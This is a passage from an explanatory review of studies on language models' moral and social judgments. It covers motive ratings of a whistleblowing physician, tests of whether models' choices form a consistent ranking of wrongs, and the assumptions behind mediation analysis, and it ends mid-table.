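The improvement does not show that InstructGPT had begun to judge as people do. Its answers about purpose were about as accurate as guesses, so they can hardly explain the improvement. Just mentioning gains and losses may have made the model more likely to rate exceptions as acceptable, and asking it irrelevant questions instead would help to test this. The researchers also supplied the steps, so even a large improvement would show which steps help a model predict people's judgments, not which steps it takes unprompted.

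One of their other checks suggests a simpler process in at least some cases. In the bathroom stories, InstructGPT gave more similar verdicts to cases with more similar wording (*r* = 0.90), though the correlation across all the cases was only 0.19. Ben, who copies the verdict on the nearest match, would produce the stronger correlation. A judge who thinks about each case might also produce it, since similar wording often describes similar situations.

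### The physician who reports fraud

Motives make a better test than the purposes of rules because people often disagree about motives. Someone who exposes a colleague may seem dutiful to one observer and spiteful to another. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) compared five models with people who had judged such a case in an earlier German study.

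The story is set in a hospital, where Dr Schmitt bills a health insurer for treatments that never took place. A colleague, Dr Bauer, finds out. In one version Bauer stays silent. In the other three, Bauer tells the hospital's compliance department, the authorities or a national newspaper. Each respondent read one version and rated 28 statements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). Twelve were about Bauer's motives, with three statements for each of four kinds:

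| Motive | Researchers' term | Example: "Dr Bauer wanted to..." |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | Deontic | do the right thing |
| Helpfulness | Prosocial | help others |
| Self-interest | Individualistic | gain an advantage for themselves |
| Hostility | Competitive | humiliate others |

The other sixteen were about Bauer's moral character, with traits such as honest, fair and loyal. The German researchers had chosen the four motives by first asking 201 people to explain in their own words why someone in a similar story acted as he did. These four were the most common.

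They then collected ratings from two samples. The first, 125 people from a university mailing list and the website of a psychology magazine, read about the fraud as a recent event in their own team. The second, 742 people from an online panel, read a version in which they had heard about it some time afterwards. Wu and Dreher gave both versions to the models and collected 200 responses for every ending, or 8,000 in total. Each prompt described a respondent from Germany with an age, gender and student status chosen to resemble the human samples.

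The table shows how much the average rating changed when Bauer reported the fraud in any way instead of staying silent, using the version for the smaller sample.

| Change in | People (95% interval) | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 8B | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character | +1.23 (0.86 to 1.60) | +1.12 | +2.27 | +2.21 | +0.62 | +2.61 |
| Duty | +2.55 (2.03 to 3.07) | +1.74 | +3.62 | +4.95 | +0.62 | +3.93 |
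| Helpfulness | −0.01 (−0.50 to 0.48) | +1.74 | +2.60 | +2.15 | +0.65 | +3.52 |
| Self-interest | −0.80 (−1.22 to −0.38) | −1.06 | −0.73 | −2.76 | −0.31 | −3.07 |
| Hostility | +0.66 (0.28 to 1.05) | −0.20 | −0.15 | +0.49 | +0.26 | −0.38 |

Both people and models rated Bauer's character higher when Bauer reported the fraud, and both gave higher ratings for duty and lower ratings for self-interest. Their ratings of helpfulness and hostility changed differently, which the character ratings alone would not have shown. People's ratings of helpful motives did not change, while every model's rose, by between 0.65 and 3.52 points. People also rated hostility higher when Bauer reported the fraud, while three of the models rated it slightly lower.

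The flat human average hides some variation. These are the average ratings of helpfulness for each ending, from the same version of the story:

| Bauer tells | People | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 8B | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 3.24 | 3.10 | 2.27 | 2.96 | 3.77 | 1.75 |
| The compliance department | 3.38 | 4.86 | 4.88 | 5.08 | 5.27 | 5.33 |
| The authorities | 3.53 | 4.87 | 4.93 | 5.15 | 4.96 | 5.33 |
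| A newspaper | 2.80 | 4.79 | 4.79 | 5.12 | 3.04 | 5.16 |

People rated reporting to the compliance department or the authorities slightly higher than staying silent, and going to the press lower, so these differences cancel out. With only about 30 people per ending, the small increases could be due to chance. In the larger sample, the rating rose only for the compliance department and again fell for the newspaper. Llama, by far the smallest of the five models, was the only one that, like people, rated the newspaper source much less helpful than the other two whistleblowers.

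People's and models' helpfulness ratings differ mostly when Bauer reports the fraud. Almost all the models' ratings are then near 5, while people's are around 3 or 3.5. When Bauer stays silent, three of the models gave ratings about the same as people's or somewhat higher. Perhaps people wondered whom the report would help, since the victim of the fraud is an insurer and the report exposes a colleague. The models may have taken "help others" to mean something closer to "do good".

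Hostility ratings show a similar pattern. People's ratings averaged 2.06 when Bauer stayed silent and 3.68 when Bauer went to the newspaper. Gemini's and Llama's ratings rose by about 1.1 points from the first ending to the second, while the other three models' ratings hardly changed.

When Bauer reports, the models rate Bauer as dutiful, helpful, not selfish and not hostile, which looks like one favourable opinion applied to every question. People's ratings are more mixed, and someone can believe that Bauer did the right thing and also enjoyed it. A judge who first decided that Bauer was good and then answered the other questions to match would produce ratings like the models', but so might a judge who inferred those motives from the story.

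#### How the motives relate to the verdict

Wu and Dreher also asked how strongly each motive rating went with the character rating. They used a regression of roughly this form:

character = *a* + *b*₁ × duty + *b*₂ × helpfulness + *b*₃ × self-interest + *b*₄ × hostility

The regression also included terms for the ending and the sample. The coefficient *b*₄ is the expected difference in character ratings between two respondents who are one point apart on hostility but agree on the other motives and read the same version.

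Among people, *b*₄ was between −0.13 and −0.15. In most of the models it was closer to zero, between −0.07 and +0.01, and the difference from people was statistically significant for four of the five. Hostile motives therefore counted less in those models' ratings. They did not count for much among people either, since a respondent who gave hostility the highest rating would be expected to rate Bauer's character only about 0.7 points lower than one who gave it the lowest.

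The exception was Gemini, but its result is hard to interpret. The difference just missed significance in the full data (*p* = 0.051) and was far from significant after the researchers left out two endings in which all of Gemini's duty ratings were the same (*p* = 0.71). Yet their supplement lists the difference as significant in all 300 smaller samples drawn from the same data. The evidence is strongest for DeepSeek and gpt-oss, for which the difference was significant in at least 99% of such samples, compared with only 59% for GPT-4o.

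#### How far the evidence goes

Depending on the model, between 45% and 71% of responses gave all three duty statements a 6, the top of the scale. Ratings of 6 can't rise, and if nearly all ratings are the same, there is little variation from which to estimate how duty relates to character. Several models' average hostility ratings are close to 1, the bottom of the scale, which causes a similar problem. This clustering at the ends of the scale is a serious problem for the regression. It matters less for the table of changes, because people's helpfulness ratings had plenty of room to rise and did not.

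The researchers did not preregister their analyses by publishing a plan before looking at the data, and they chose one comparison after inspecting the human results. The second human sample rated Bauer's duty 0.34 points lower than the first, whereas no model's ratings differed by more than 0.07 between the two versions of the story. Models may be less sensitive to how someone learned of the events. But the human samples also differed in age and recruitment, and Wu and Dreher acknowledge that the comparison can't isolate the reason.

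The models also gave their motive and character ratings in the same response, as part of a list of 28 numbers, so a high rating for "honest" could have followed from a high rating for "help others" or just from a run of high numbers. People also answered both sets of questions in one sitting. The regression therefore describes which ratings go together, but does not establish that anyone inferred a motive first and used it to judge Bauer's character.

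Finally, this comparison uses only one story, which was given to the models in English but which people presumably read in German. A phrase like "help others" may not mean quite the same thing in both languages. The rise in helpfulness is large enough in four of the models that translation seems unlikely to explain all of it, but we would need other stories to know whether models generally judge whistleblowers, or people who do the right thing, so favorably.

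### Checking whether choices form a ranking

Ratings show only what a judge reports when asked. Researchers can also predict the pattern a proposed process would produce in the verdicts, then look for it. Suppose a judge compares wrongs two at a time by how bad each one is. If she finds cruelty worse than cheating, and cheating worse than disloyalty, she must also find cruelty worse than disloyalty. This property is called transitivity, and without it no ranking of the three wrongs can fit her choices.

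Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested five models for transitivity. They used seven kinds of wrong: physical harm, emotional harm, unfairness, restricting someone's freedom, disrespect for authority, disloyalty and impurity. A model might have to decide whether it is worse for a boy to set traps for stray cats or for an American ambassador to joke abroad about the stupidity of Americans. The researchers wrote out all 21 pairs of wrongs at six levels of severity and presented each pair in both orders, which gave 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in total. They read the probability of each choice directly from the model's first token.

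Because the choices are probabilities, there is more than one way to define a consistent ranking. The researchers used three tests.

| Test | What the choices must look like | Sets that passed, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak utility | One ranking fits the more likely choice in every pair | 36 |
| High certainty | One ranking fits, and every choice has a probability of at least 90% | 8 |
| Random utility | The probabilities could come from drawing a ranking at random before each choice, from a fixed mix of rankings | 13 |

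The third test allows for a judge of two minds, who sometimes puts fairness first and sometimes loyalty. It still restricts the probabilities. Let *P*(*x*,*y*) be the probability of judging *x* worse than *y*. The rankings that put *x* above *y* and those that put *y* above *z* must overlap in at least *P*(*x*,*y*) + *P*(*y*,*z*) − 1 of the draws. Every ranking in the overlap also puts *x* above *z*, so

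*P*(*x*,*z*) ≥ *P*(*x*,*y*) + *P*(*y*,*z*) − 1

To pass the third test, a model that always finds cruelty worse than cheating and cheating worse than disloyalty must also always find cruelty worse than disloyalty. If it did so only half the time, it would fail this test but could still pass the first.

The result of 36 out of 60 is far from random, although Wasson and colleagues stress how often the models failed. Tossing a coin for each of the 21 pairs would produce a consistent ranking only 0.24% of the time. GPT-5.2 did best, passing the first test in 10 of its 12 sets and the second in 6. The choices therefore show some order, but it is weak in most of the models.

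The effect of presentation order is a bigger problem for the idea that the models weigh the two wrongs. When the researchers swapped the first and second options, the ranking or the violations of transitivity changed in 26 of 30 comparisons. Some of these changes were small, such as two neighbouring wrongs trading places, but others were drastic. In one set, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst of the seven wrongs before the swap and as the second least bad after it. People's moral choices also shift with order and framing. The researchers cite earlier work in which human moral judgments satisfied transitivity, but they did not give their own test to people, so their results don't establish a difference between people and models.

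Averaging each model's choices over all 12 sets made the models look much more consistent. Four of the five then passed both the first and the third test, and all four ranked physical harm as worst and disloyalty as least bad, as most people in an earlier study had done. Yet Gemini, one of the four, had failed the third test in every individual set, and for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking matched none of the rankings from their individual sets.

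The researchers call this ranking an artefact of averaging. That may be too strong, because averaging over both orders is the standard way to cancel a preference for the first or second option, and what remains could be a real but weak tendency. The ranking could also come from the choice of examples, since people rated the physical harms as more serious than the disloyal acts at every level of severity. In either case, the average describes a tendency over many choices and is poor evidence that the model used such a ranking to make any one of them.

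A model may weigh the two wrongs and still fail the test if a preference for the first option sometimes decides close cases. The researchers also switched off reasoning, and a model might be more consistent if it wrote out its thoughts before choosing. Passing proves little by itself, because a judge who always picked the longer sentence would also have a perfectly consistent ranking, for a reason unrelated to morality.

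## Testing for an intermediate step with mediation analysis

People are more likely to say that a visitor broke a rule if the visit defeated the rule's purpose. This may be because the visit seems wrong to them, which raises their violation ratings. Flanagan and colleagues' results for rules with evil purposes fit this explanation. Perceived wrongness would then be a mediator, a variable that a feature of the case changes and that in turn changes the judgment. Mediation analysis estimates how much of an effect passes through a mediator. Psychologists have long used it to study people, and some researchers have now used it to study language models.

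### Splitting an effect in two

Let *X* be 1 if the visitor defeated the purpose of the rule and 0 if not. Let *M* be a respondent's rating of how wrong the act was, and *Y* the same respondent's rating of how clearly the visitor broke the rule. Leaving out constants, the analysis assumes that the ratings arise like this:

*M* = *aX* + error

*Y* = *c′X* + *bM* + error

Defeating the purpose raises the wrongness rating by *a* points, and each extra point of wrongness raises the violation rating by *b* points. The remaining coefficient, *c′*, is the direct effect, which is whatever *X* does to *Y* without changing *M*. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

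*Y* = (*c′* + *ab*)*X* + error

so the total effect of *X* is *c′* + *ab*. The product *ab* is the indirect effect, the part that goes through wrongness.

Suppose *a* = 2, *b* = 0.6 and *c′* = 0.8. Defeating the purpose then makes the act seem 2 points more wrong, which raises the violation rating by 1.2 points. The direct effect adds 0.8, so the total effect on the rating is 2 points, 60% of which goes through wrongness.

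A researcher can estimate *a* by subtracting the average wrongness rating for one version of the case from the average for the other. Estimating *b* requires a regression that compares respondents who read the same version. If those who rate the act one point more wrong give violation ratings 0.6 points higher on average, *b* is 0.6.

Researchers usually judge the precision of *ab* with a bootstrap. A program draws respondents at random from the sample until it has a new sample of the same size, in which some people appear more than once and others not at all. It calculates *ab* for the new sample, repeats the process thousands of times, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. If the range excludes zero, researchers call the indirect effect significant, which means only that *ab* is unlikely to be due to chance in who took part. The bootstrap uses the same two equations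 throughout, so it cannot test whether they describe how the ratings came about.

### Assumptions behind the estimate

The mediation analysis requires wrongness to come before the violation judgment, but the regressions don't test this order. A statistics textbook section titled *Criticisms of Mediation* calls the causal order "purely an assumption that we make" and says its plausibility depends on how well we can justify the time order.

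The analysis also assumes that nothing unmeasured affects both ratings, which is usually the hardest assumption to defend. The researcher randomly assigns respondents to versions, so this problem doesn't bias the estimates of *a* and the total effect, but the wrongness ratings are not randomly assigned. A strict respondent will probably give high ratings for both wrongness and violation, which would make *b* positive even if neither rating affects the other. In an example from *Three Mediation Stories Three Analytic Strategies* (2018), moving to an affluent neighbourhood may reduce depression by reducing people's exposure to violence, but those who encounter violence may differ from those who don't in other ways that also affect depression.

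Unmeasured mediators cause a similar problem. A visitor who defeats the purpose may also seem rude, and people who find him rude will tend to judge what he did as wrong. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, points out that if a researcher measures only one of two correlated mediators, its estimated effect will include some of the other's.

Simple mediation analysis also assumes that an extra point of wrongness has the same effect in both versions of the case. This may well be false for rules, since blame raised the law students' violation ratings much more for acts that broke only the text than for acts that defeated only the purpose. More general definitions avoid the assumption. *Uncovering Causal Mechanisms* (Chetty and Imai, 2025) defines the direct effect as the effect of a treatment with the mediator held constant, and the indirect effect as the effect through the mediator. Under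 these definitions, the direct effect can depend on the level at which the mediator is held.

Even a true mediator can look weak if the ratings measure it badly. Suppose half of the variation in wrongness ratings among people who read the same version is noise, such as careless clicking. The estimate of *b* in the example then falls from 0.6 to 0.3. As a result, the estimated indirect effect halves to 0.6 points, and the estimated direct effect grows by 0.6 points.

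Multiplying the average *a* by the average *b* can also misstate the average indirect effect. For example, defeating the purpose might raise *M* by one point in half the respondents and lower it by one point in the rest. Each one-point increase in *M* might then raise *Y* by one point in the first half and lower it by one point in the second. Everyone would have an indirect effect of +1, but the average *a* and the average *b* would both be zero, so their product would be zero.

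### Three processes that produce the same data

The numbers in the example could also come from people who judge in the opposite order, first deciding whether the visitor broke the rule and then rating the act as more wrong if he did. Or they could come from people whose two ratings don't affect each other but both depend on how strict the person is. In the table, *U* is strictness, which has a variance of 1 and is unrelated to *X*. All errors are independent and normally distributed.

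| | Wrongness first | Violation first | Strictness behind both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness rating | *M* = 2*X* + error (variance 5/3) | *M* = *Y* + error (variance 2/3) | *M* = 2*X* + 1.25*U* + error (variance 5/48) |
| Violation rating | *Y* = 0.8*X* + 0.6*M* + error (variance 0.4) | *Y* = 2*X* + error (variance 1) | *Y* = 2*X* + 0.8*U* + error (variance 0.36) |
| Effect of *X* on *Y* that really goes through *M* | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
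| Indirect effect according to the analysis | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

In all three processes, defeating the purpose raises both average ratings by 2 points. Among respondents who read the same version, the variances and covariance of the ratings are also the same in all three. The violation rating has a variance of 1, calculated as 0.6² × 5/3 + 0.4 in the first process and 0.8² + 0.36 in the third, and set directly to 1 in the second. The wrongness rating has a variance of 5/3. The covariance, which measures how far the two ratings rise and fall together, is 0.6 × 5/3 = 1 in the first process, equals the variance of *Y* in the second, and is 1.25 × 0.8 = 1 in the third.

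Averages, variances and covariances fully determine a normal distribution, so the three processes produce identical data. The regression estimates *b* as the covariance divided by the variance of *M*, which is 0.6 for all three. More respondents would make this estimate more precise but would not show which process produced it. Real ratings are whole numbers with a minimum and a maximum, so the data from the three processes would not match perfectly, but small departures from a normal curve would be a poor basis for deciding what people thought first.

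Pek and Hoyle (2016), in *On the (In)Validity of Tests of Simple Mediation*, describe such equivalent models as inherent in simple mediation. Rohrer and colleagues (2022), in *That's a Lot to Process! Pitfalls of Popular Path Models*, explain that neither reversing the arrows nor comparing how well the models fit can identify the right one. In the example, when *M* and *Y* are swapped, the whole effect of *X* on wrongness goes through the violation rating, with no direct effect. This result is simpler than the original, but it would be just as simple if people had judged wrongness first.

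They do recommend a more limited test. Some processes predict that two variables are unrelated once we hold a third constant, and data can contradict that prediction. The violation-first process in the table predicts that wrongness ratings do not depend on *X* among people who gave the same violation rating. If the ratings did depend on *X*, that process would be wrong as it stands, but a defender could still keep the same order by adding a direct effect of *X* on wrongness.

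### Model jurors

In *LLMs as Jurors*, Sun, Zappalà and colleagues (2025) used mediation analysis to look for the reasons behind models' verdicts. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 an eight-page transcript of a fictional sexual assault trial, which Fraser and co-workers had earlier given to human mock jurors. The transcript had 24 versions, which differed in the defendant's race (Black or White), his job (landscaper or dentist), the number of accusers (one or five), and the time between the alleged assault and the report (5, 20 or 35 years). Each model judged each version 32 times, for 2,304 responses in total.

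The models first answered nine questions, mostly about possible mediators. For example, they rated how much the defendant seemed like a typical sex offender and how strong the accuser's memory was likely to be. They then estimated the probability of guilt from 0 to 100 and gave a verdict.

The models returned a guilty verdict in 21% of cases, compared with 49% for the human jurors. But the models' average probability of guilt was higher, at about 64 versus 59. White defendants fared worse than Black defendants, as in the human study, with 1.58 times the odds of a guilty verdict. The odds were 18 times as high with five accusers as with one. A short delay also counted against the defendant, though it had made little difference to people.

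The table shows how each proposed mediator correlated with the feature of the case and with the probability of guilt.

| Feature of the case | Proposed mediator | Correlation with the feature | Correlation with guilt | Significant mediation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White defendant | Seems a typical sex offender | 0.07 | 0.66 | Yes |
| White defendant | Shame at his behaviour | 0.09 | 0.57 | Yes |
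| White defendant | His credibility | −0.12 | −0.51 | Yes |
| White defendant | Worry about appearing racist | −0.43 | −0.08 | No |
| Dentist | His credibility | −0.04 | −0.51 | No |
| Five accusers | Would offend in many situations | 0.58 | 0.71 | Yes |
| Five accusers | Accuser's credibility | 0.23 | 0.55 | Yes |
| Longer delay | Strength of accuser's memory | −0.19 | 0.41 | Yes |

Sun and colleagues conclude that the models associated White defendants more strongly with sexual assault, and that this partly explains the bias against them. The evidence for this path is weak, because race accounts for only about half a percent of the variation in how typical an offender the defendant seemed. This effect is statistically significant mainly because there are 2,304 responses.

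The other half of the path, from *M* to *Y*, is probably inflated. Having five accusers made the defendant seem a more typical offender and also raised the probability of guilt, so the number of accusers is a common cause of *M* and *Y*. Based on the published figures, holding the number of accusers constant reduces the correlation between typicality and guilt from 0.66 to roughly 0.5.

The correlations also pool three models that differ in their average ratings, so *b* may partly reflect which model gave the response.

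The path from five accusers to guilt avoids the first of these problems, because the number of accusers is the *X* in that analysis. But a model that has already judged the defendant guilty of several assaults will naturally rate him as someone who would offend in many situations, so the rating may restate the judgment.

The same doubt applies to shame. Sun and colleagues included it to test for the black sheep effect, people's tendency to judge wrongdoers from their own group more harshly, but they concede that their shame question may be a poor measure of this effect. They also report that the data violated the assumptions of their analyses, and that worry about appearing racist became a significant mediator when they tested several mediators together.

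The comparison with people is also limited. Sun and colleagues compared the models' paths with explanations that others had proposed for human jurors, not with the same analysis of human ratings. They also ran the mediation analyses on the probability of guilt rather than on the verdicts, so the analyses do not cover the step from probability to verdict, where people and models differ most.

### The human path in 36 of 37 models

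*Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) is a much larger test with human data for the same path, though it concerns work rather than morality. It started from a survey of 263 Lithuanian employees. The hypothesis was that people with better attitudes to change at work are more engaged in their jobs, and that engagement improves their performance. With all variables in standard deviations, *a* was 0.42, *b* was 0.39 and *c′* was 0.21. The indirect effect was 0.16 (bootstrap interval 0.10 to 0.24), out of a total effect of 0.37. Nobody assigned the employees their attitudes, so here even *a* and the total effect could reflect some other difference between people.

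Thirty-seven models then answered as 100 of these employees. For each employee, the model received eleven facts, such as age, position and sector, and answered all 68 questions in one reply. The indirect effect was positive in every model except Grok 4.20. The median across models was 0.42, compared with 0.16 in humans, and five models had effects between 0.69 and 1.19.

To find out whether the models had reproduced a real structure, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also tested seven paths that had no significant indirect effect among the employees. The median model showed a significant indirect effect on two of them, and GPT-5.4 mini on six, even though GPT-5.4 mini's indirect effect on the main path was within 0.04 of the human value. Matching the human result on one path is therefore weak evidence that a model's answers are related to one another in the way people's are.

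Even a program with no language model in it can reproduce the human indirect effect. A Gaussian copula generates artificial answers that copy the spread of human answers to each question and the correlations between questions. One fitted to all 263 employees matched the human indirect effect almost exactly and produced none of the false paths. The copula has no attitudes and goes through no steps, but it copies the correlations, which are all that the mediation analysis uses.

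The models may exaggerate the indirect effect less than they appear to. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), a follow-up by the same researchers, scored the real answers of the 100 employees whose profiles the models had received. Those scores imply an indirect effect of about 0.3 in this group, nearly twice the value for all 263 employees. An estimate from 100 people is evidently imprecise, and Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė warn against treating a single mediation value from a sample of this size as a property of a model.

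### Before, after or in another conversation

People presumably form an impression of an act whether or not anyone asks them to rate it, and their rating reflects that impression more or less accurately. A model's written rating can also affect the ratings that follow. For example, writing a 6 for wrongness may raise the model's next rating, for violation. The possible effects therefore depend on where the researcher asks for the wrongness rating.

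| Where the model rates wrongness | Can this number affect the violation rating? | Can the violation rating affect this number? |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in the same conversation | Yes | No |
| Later in the same conversation | No | Yes |
| In a separate conversation | No | No |

A shared impression of the case could link the two ratings in all three arrangements. Asking for wrongness first therefore doesn't ensure that the model judges wrongness first. By the time it writes its first rating, its internal activity may already favour a guilty verdict and push every answer in that direction. A reasoning model such as o1 may even write the verdict in its hidden text before giving any answers.

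Sun and colleagues' pilot study did not include the nine extra questions. GPT-4o and Claude gave an average probability of guilt of 63.3 in the pilot and about 62.1 in the main study. More importantly, the pilot also showed the bias against White defendants and more guilty verdicts after short delays, so the models did not need to write down a rating of typicality or memory to produce these effects. If typicality is a mediator, it must also operate inside the model when the model writes no rating.

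In other tasks, earlier answers clearly affect later ones. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė had five models answer a questionnaire on behalf of 30 employees, either in one conversation or split across twelve. Splitting it changed scores by an average of 0.28 to 1.26, depending on the model, where 1 means the average change was as large as the spread of changes across employees. Repeating the same questionnaire for 100 employees changed scores by only about 0.09, though chance differences would be somewhat larger with 30.

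The follow-up tested 14 "decision models", which return a probability for each point on a rating scale instead of writing text. When the researchers sent one of them, Tev1 4B, the questions in three separate requests, 98% of its answers stayed the same, as many as when they repeated the same request. Its answer to one question can therefore have had little effect on its answer to another. It still showed four of the seven false paths, probably because of the profile. A description that suggests a motivated manager can raise the ratings for attitudes, engagement and performance together. This is the third process in the earlier table, with the profile in place of strictness.

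Asking about wrongness and violation in separate conversations also leaves no meaningful way to pair individual ratings, so the two sets of ratings should be uncorrelated within one version of a case. A researcher can only compare averages across cases, which reduces 240 runs of 16 cases to 16 data points. A correlation between these averages would show that the model treats the same cases as wrong and as violations, which is compatible with any order of steps.

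Models are easier to study than people in one respect. Suppose a model without hidden reasoning reads a case, rates wrongness and then rates the violation. If the text before the first rating is identical in every run, the computation is identical too, and whether the model outputs a 5 or a 6 depends only on random sampling. Differences in strictness or mood, which could affect both of a person's ratings, therefore can't explain a link between the model's ratings. If the runs with a 6 then produce higher violation ratings, the written number must have caused the difference.

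This removes the most troublesome assumption, but only for the effect of the written number. It does not show whether the model would have considered wrongness without being asked. The first rating also has to vary enough between runs, and if the model gives several ratings, the comparison has to hold the earlier ones constant. Sun and colleagues' 32 runs per version would allow a small analysis of this kind for GPT-4o. It would be harder for Claude, whose probabilities of guilt had a standard deviation of only 2.7 points.

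### The case for using it anyway

Many critics of mediation analysis object mainly to how confidently researchers interpret it. Bullock, Green and Ha (2010), in *Yes, but what's the mechanism?*, argue that estimates are likely to be biased when researchers haven't manipulated the mediator, and that some threats remain even when they have. Rohrer and colleagues accept that psychologists should want to understand processes, but think a single study can rarely provide a satisfying answer.

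Defenders of mediation analysis agree that its assumptions are strong. *Causal Mediation Analysis with an Application to a Job Search* describes them as untestable and proposes a sensitivity analysis, which calculates how the result would change if the assumptions were false. In the no-shoes example, the two ratings have a correlation of 0.77 among respondents who read the same version. If something unmeasured gave the errors in the two equations a correlation of 0.5, the true indirect effect would be 0.63 instead of 1.2, and if that correlation were 0.77, the effect would be zero.

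Among people, a correlation that high would require a very strong shared influence. It seems more plausible for a model that rates a whistleblower as dutiful, helpful and unselfish all at once, as several models did in Wu and Dreher's study.

Researchers can also learn from *a* alone, which is better protected than *b*. In that study, reporting the fraud made Dr Bauer seem more helpful to every model but not, on average, to people. For people, *a* was therefore about zero, and so is the product *ab*, whatever *b* is. In the models, helpfulness could be a step between the report and a better opinion of Bauer's character. There is no sign of such a step in the human averages, but it could still exist in some people if reporting made Bauer seem more helpful to them and less helpful to others.

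## Changing one step at a time in an experiment

Mediation analysis gives the same result whether people judge wrongness before or after deciding that someone broke a rule. An experiment can distinguish these orders by changing how wrong the act seems and checking whether the violation judgment changes. For example, some respondents could read about a visitor who keeps her brand-new shoes on because her feet hurt, and others about one who keeps them on to annoy her host. Both break the no-shoes rule as worded and leave the floor clean, so a difference in violation ratings must come from the visitor's motive.

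Another design varies the resources available for a judgment, such as how much time people have or how much text a model may write before it answers. This can show whether part of the process needs deliberation. Researchers can also use a blocked pathway, which is a way a manipulation can affect people but not a model. For example, a time limit gives people less time to think but has no such effect on a model that answers with one token.

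### Making an act seem more wrong

Suppose the spiteful motive raises wrongness ratings by 2 points and violation ratings by 1.2. If spite affects the violation rating only by making the act seem more wrong, each point of wrongness adds 0.6 points to the violation rating. If people decide about the violation first, or if strict people give high ratings for both, making the act seem more wrong would not change the violation ratings.

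Flanagan and colleagues used this design in their study of the mistreated dog. The study suggests that disapproval can affect the judgment, but it doesn't yet explain why people count defeating a rule's purpose as a violation. To test whether disapproval is the reason, a researcher needs an act that defeats the purpose without seeming wrong. The rules with evil purposes roughly met this condition, and defeating those purposes barely raised the ratings.

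Editing a vignette rarely changes just one thing. A spiteful visitor may also seem more likely to have read the rule, which could itself raise the violation rating. If that impression accounts for 0.8 of the 1.2 points in the example, each point of wrongness adds only 0.2 points to the violation rating instead of 0.6.

To check an edit, researchers can show the two versions to a separate group and ask for every rating that might matter. Only the intended rating should change much. Flanagan and colleagues ran part of this check before their study of obvious and obscure purposes. They asked 78 people how likely each purpose was, given the rule. The average was 78% for the obvious purposes and 34% for the obscure ones, so the edit changed likelihood as intended. But they did not report a similar check of how important the purposes seemed, which may also have differed. Making the same change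 in several ways also helps, since a sore foot, a phone call and a fire are unlikely to have the same side effects.

### Emotion in the case and in the judge

Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, measured how much a small edit changes models' moral judgments. They took short descriptions of everyday acts, such as buying a purebred puppy instead of adopting one, and added that the person did it "feeling joy" or "feeling remorse". GPT-5.1 picked one positive and one negative emotion for each act from a list of twelve. Seven models then rated how acceptable each version was on a scale from 1 to 7.

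One of their two datasets consists of groups of four similar claims, two reasonable and two unreasonable. For example, it is reasonable to expect your boyfriend to take you to dinner because it is your anniversary, but not because you cheated on him. The researchers counted how often an emotion reversed the ratings within a group, so that the unreasonable claims were rated higher on average than the reasonable ones.

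| Model | Rating change, positive emotion | Rating change, negative emotion | Groups reversed (positive / negative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.76 | −1.30 | 11% / 20% |
| Qwen 3 8B | +0.90 | −1.09 | 18% / 19% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | +0.74 | −0.13 | 14% / 16% |
| Qwen 3 30B | +0.79 | −0.10 | 3% / 4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.15 | −0.42 | 7% / 7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.06 | −0.44 | 3% / 4% |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.22 | −0.29 | 4% / 3% |

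The paper describes this as reversing up to 20% of binary moral judgments, but the figure refers to groups of claims, not single verdicts. Small models may also have rated the reasonable and unreasonable claims more similarly to begin with, which would make their order easier to reverse.

Remorse made acts more acceptable and relief made them less so, which suggests that the emotions did more than make an act sound pleasant or unpleasant. Saim and Jiang suggest that remorse implies that the person recognises a wrong, while relief implies that she expected trouble. Either edit changes what a reader believes about the person, as well as the mood of the sentence.

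A more basic problem is that the theory behind the experiment is about the *judge's* feelings. According to the theory, people in a good mood judge more kindly because they mistake their mood for information about the case. The edits instead describe the feelings of the person who acts, which a sensible judge may well consider relevant. The shifts are therefore weak evidence that emotion biases the models.

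Saim and Jiang conclude that people do not shift their ratings as models do, but their human comparison doesn't establish this. Four people rated 100 of the acts, and their average ratings were 3.8 without an emotion, 4.0 with a positive one and 4.1 with a negative one. Adding a negative emotion changed individual averages by between −0.26 and +0.85, so a larger sample might give a different result. Each person also rated all three versions of an act and could notice that the act was the same, while the models rated each version separately.

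Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tried two ways of changing the emotional state of the model making the judgment. One was to tell the model in the prompt that it felt an emotion, such as disgust. The other was to add a pattern associated with that emotion to the model's internal activity while it wrote. A prompted model may simply act out what the user seems to want. The paper gives the example of a model that turns down a good gamble because the user wants it to show fear. Models prompted with even mild fear never gambled. Changing the internal activity had smaller and less reliable effects, but the models still responded to how good the gamble was.

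For moral judgment, the researchers used cases such as a man who eats his dog after a car has killed it. In separate prompts, the model rated how wrong the act was, how much it deserved punishment, how harmful it was and how bad its consequences were. Disgust raised condemnation, which was the average of the wrongness and punishment ratings. With or without disgust, acts rated as more harmful and as having worse consequences received more condemnation.

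Some psychologists think disgust makes people condemn an act by making it seem more harmful. If so, harm ratings should rise along with condemnation. If disgust increases condemnation in some other way, condemnation should rise even among acts with the same harm rating. Tak and colleagues describe mainly an upward shift in condemnation, which fits the second explanation better. However, their planned tests of disgust covered condemnation but not harm, and the two would stay correlated under either explanation.

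Disgust might also make the model agree with any statement. The researchers could check this with another of their statements, "I would engage in this behavior", since a model that agrees with everything would agree with that too, but their planned tests of this statement covered only sadness.

### Time pressure in people

Flanagan and colleagues tested whether people need time to apply a rule's text or its purpose. They gave 359 online participants short cases about eight rules. One group had to answer within 4 seconds. The other had to wait 15 seconds before answering, saw the case again next to the question, and had to explain each answer briefly in writing. The table shows how many said the person violated the rule.

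| The act goes against | Within 4 seconds | After 15 seconds |
|---|---|---|
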